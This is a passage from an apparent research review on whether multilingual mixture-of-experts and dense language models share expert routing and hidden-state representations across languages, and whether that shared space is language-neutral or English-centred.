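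Averaging can also create apparent differences in routing between languages. Suppose an English sentence has equal numbers of noun and verb tokens, and the router sends nouns to expert 1 and verbs to expert 2 in both languages. If the tokeniser splits each French noun into three tokens but keeps each verb as one, the averages are (0.5, 0.5) in English and (0.75, 0.25) in French. The divergence is 0.034, even though each word goes to the same expert as its translation.

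Ye and colleagues provide the best evidence at the level of single tokens. They ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through GPT-OSS-20B and recorded each token's first-choice expert in layers 8 to 16. They grouped tokens with the same first-choice expert in all nine layers. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible sequences of experts, so tokens with no common influence on their routing would rarely match. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and a Chinese word for blood lipids.

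This shows that languages sometimes share experts for the same words, which the averages alone could not establish, but it doesn't show how often. Ye and colleagues describe the groups as representative of thousands of others, but they did not count how often a word and its translation take the same path. They also recorded only one of the four experts that each token uses per layer. Researchers could measure the rate by using word-alignment software on parallel text, then comparing how often translated pairs and random pairs of the same part of speech take the same path.

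### Routing and hidden states in the same model

Ye and colleagues also clustered tokens by the visible part, the blind part and the whole hidden state in the same middle layers of GPT-OSS. Samples of ten tokens from a cluster contained on average 4.3 different tokens when the clustering used the visible part, 1.1 when it used the blind part and 1.4 when it used the whole state. Clusters based on the whole state thus mostly repeat one token, while clusters based on the visible part group different tokens with a similar function. Looking only at routing would therefore make the model's representations of these tokens seem more alike than they are.

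Labzin and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a fine-tuned version of OLMoE. When they reconstructed the routing from the 63 directions in which the hidden states vary most, they recovered 67% of the selected experts, compared with 99.8% from the 63 directions the router uses. A similarity measure based on the largest differences between hidden states can therefore miss much of what determines routing.

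An older comparison of routing weights and hidden states is less informative than it seems. Li and Zhou (2024), in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, used each to measure the similarity of 6,216 pairs of sentences in DeepSeekMoE-16B. The two sets of similarities had a rank correlation of 0.51, which Li and Zhou call low. But when they changed only the prompt around the sentences, similarities based on hidden states had a correlation of just 0.52 with each other, so routing weights agreed with hidden states almost as well as hidden states agreed across prompts. The comparison also set the routing of all layers against the hidden state of the last layer, and it involved no translations.

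Park and colleagues found a stronger correlation on mixed-language questions, which is more relevant here, but they did not break it down by layer. Together, these results suggest that similar routing is a fair but incomplete guide to similar hidden states. The evidence still lacks a correlation for each layer on translated sentences, calculated separately for the parts of the hidden state that the router does and does not use.

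### The same pattern in dense models

If shared routing reflects a shared representation, dense models should have one too, since they also learn to predict text in several languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They split the computation of the feed-forward networks into features and calculated how evenly each feature was active across the five languages. In 12-layer models, features in the middle layers were more widely shared across languages than those in the early and late layers, whether English made up 20% or 90% of the training text. Four-layer models did not show this pattern.

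They also found a counterpart to Qwen3's late experts, a small set of features in the final layers that largely determined the output language. By changing these features, the researchers could suppress one language and substitute another. Arabic words often entered the model in small fragments, and the model used up to its first three layers to reassemble them. That fits the suggestion that Qwen3's early language-exclusive experts mainly help it recognise words.

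Studies of dense models also disagree about the early layers. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites work that found language-specific neurons mainly in the later layers of newer models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 3.1. This resembles the routing in Nemotron and in Khandelwal and colleagues' version of OLMoE. Dense models have no routers or load-balancing loss, so those cannot be the only reasons models differ near the input.

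Martins and Dunn (October 2026) dispute that the middle layers are free of language-specific information. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, they ran 400,000 parallel sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French through Llama 3.2 1B, a dense model with 16 layers. They averaged each language's hidden states to find its centre, then checked which centre each sentence was closest to. Even in layer 8, 98 to 99% of sentences were closest to the centre of their own language.

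They conclude that language matters more than content in every layer, but this test can't show that. Each language's centre is an average over hundreds of thousands of sentences, so differences in subject matter largely cancel out. A sentence with even a small consistent mark of its language will therefore be closest to that language's centre, however much it resembles its translation. A better test would be whether a sentence's nearest neighbour is its translation or an unrelated sentence in the same language.

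Harrasse and colleagues found widely shared middle-layer features in the same Llama model. The two results are compatible if most features are shared and a few directions encode the language. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that mixture-of-experts models are similar, and that they encode the language mostly in directions that don't affect routing. A model probably has to keep this information through its middle layers to answer in the right language.

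The evidence for a large mixture-of-experts model comes only from hidden states. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, using sentences from novels in English and six other languages. For each English sentence, they found the English sentence with the most similar hidden state, then checked how close the translations of the two sentences were to each other. The match was best in the central layers. Hungarian followed the same pattern across layers as the other languages, but its match was weaker.

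Their measure compares distances only within each language, so it would give a perfect score even if English and Hungarian occupied entirely separate regions with the same internal layout. A router would easily distinguish these regions if they were separated along directions that affect its routing. Measuring DeepSeek-V3's routing on the same sentences would therefore test whether translations are close to each other, not just whether the two languages have the same layout.

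### What discrete choices add

Researchers who label a neuron in a dense model as French or German must choose a threshold above which it counts as active. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that the router doesn't select for a token doesn't process that token, so researchers don't need a threshold to decide whether the expert ran. They still need thresholds to label an expert as exclusive to one language.

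Researchers can also easily switch experts off or on. Masking and steering experiments have shown that the choice of experts affects the language of an answer, and there is weaker evidence that it affects accuracy. Switching experts is convenient, but the experiments on dense models show that researchers can also change features and hidden states directly. An expert is a coarser unit than either of these, because it usually serves several unrelated functions.

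The split into visible and blind parts would allow a more precise experiment. Researchers could replace only the blind part of a French sentence's hidden state with that of its English translation. The layer would select the same experts, so any immediate change would come from the difference in their input. The replacement would also affect routing in later layers, so the experiment would have to hold expert selection fixed there too. Ye and colleagues propose similar interventions but leave open whether the two parts have separate effects on a model's behaviour.

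### A neutral space or an English-centred one

Researchers interpret the shared middle layers in two ways. In a language-neutral space, French and Chinese sentences with the same meaning have similar hidden states that belong to no particular language. In an English-centred space, the model turns both into something close to its representation of the English sentence. Some researchers describe this as translating into English to reason, others as a space of concepts with a bias towards English. The readings lead to different predictions:

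| Measurement in the middle layers | Language-neutral | English-centred |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence between French and Chinese | Similar to their divergence from English | Clearly larger than their divergence from English |
| Words closest to the hidden states | From no particular language | English |
| Model trained without English | Languages still share a space | Sharing depends on another dominant language |
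| Predicting one language's hidden states from another's | Equally easy in both directions | Easier from English |

Bandarkar and colleagues' curves flatten when the reference language is not English, which they take as a sign that the shared representations are centred on English. But a space that isn't centred on any language can produce the same result if the model has learned English best.

To see why, suppose each language's routing lies some distance from a common centre, in a direction unrelated to the others. Plain Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves like a squared distance, so the divergence between two languages is the sum of their offsets, meaning their divergences from the centre. In the neutral case, let the offsets be 0.02 for English, 0.04 for French, 0.08 for Bengali and 0.20 for Bambara. In the English-centred case, English is the centre, so its offset is zero, and the other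 offsets are unchanged.

| Pair | Neutral | English-centred |
|---|---|---|
| English–French | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| English–Bengali | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| English–Bambara | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| French–Bengali | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| French–Bambara | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Bengali–Bambara | 0.28 | 0.28 |

If the divergence near the input and output is about 0.30 for every pair, the curve for Bengali dips by 0.20 or 0.22 when English is the reference, 0.18 when French is, and only 0.02 when Bambara is. The curves flatten in both cases, so we can't use the flattening to distinguish between them.

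The divergences for three languages together can. English's own offset is

$$a_{\text{En}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(D_{\text{En,Fr}} + D_{\text{En,Bn}} - D_{\text{Fr,Bn}}\bigr)$$

This comes to 0.02 in the neutral case and zero in the English-centred one. The calculation requires languages that are not closely related, because related languages would be offset in similar directions. It also requires plain divergence, because the entropy-normalised version isn't additive in this way. Anyone who has computed each language's routing already has the data to compare every pair.

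Dense models provide more direct evidence. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared hidden states for 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs, using unrelated sentences as a baseline. In all four model families tested, the hidden states of translations were most similar, relative to this baseline, in the middle layers. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies a model's final prediction step to an earlier layer to find the words closest to its hidden state. From about layer 17 until layer 31, Llama-3's hidden states for Chinese text were closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese one. Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, showed the reverse, with hidden states for English text closer to the Chinese word. BLOOM, whose training data were more balanced, had no clear dominant language in the middle layers, although its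 hidden states for translations were similar there too.

Sharing therefore doesn't require a dominant language, but a dominant language does affect the shared space. Harrasse and colleagues trained one model on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, and its features were again most widely shared in the middle layers. This shows that a shared space doesn't require English, though English may still have a special role in models trained mostly on English.

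Results from DeepSeek-V3 fit a language-neutral shared representation better than an English-based one. Acevedo and colleagues found that English and its translations predicted each other equally well in the central layers, while English was the better predictor in roughly the last quarter of layers. If the model converted Italian sentences into imperfect copies of English ones, English should also have been the better predictor in the central layers. But most of the languages tested were well-resourced European ones, for which such copies might be too accurate to give English a visible advantage.

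Languages more distant from English may not fully join the shared space. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that Japanese and Korean hidden states remained partly separate from English ones even in the middle layers, while Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout. The paper treats English as the centre, so it doesn't test whether Japanese and Korean would be closer to some other common point.

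English has a modest advantage in intervention experiments. In the Japanese maths test in *RA-MoE*, steering routing towards English helped most, but steering it towards Chinese or Spanish also helped. Wu and colleagues changed the sentiment of Llama-3's Spanish and Chinese text by adding the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" to the model's middle layers. This worked about as well as using words from those languages. The result fits both readings, since the English words would work whether the space was neutral or English.

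The evidence fits a shared space that does not depend on English but leans towards whichever language dominates the training data. For routing, this is still an extrapolation from findings on hidden states and dense models. Training a mixture-of-experts model on equal shares of several languages, without English, would test it directly. If the languages still shared routing in the middle layers, and routing differed by similar amounts between all pairs of unrelated languages, the shared space would not need to be centred on any one of them.
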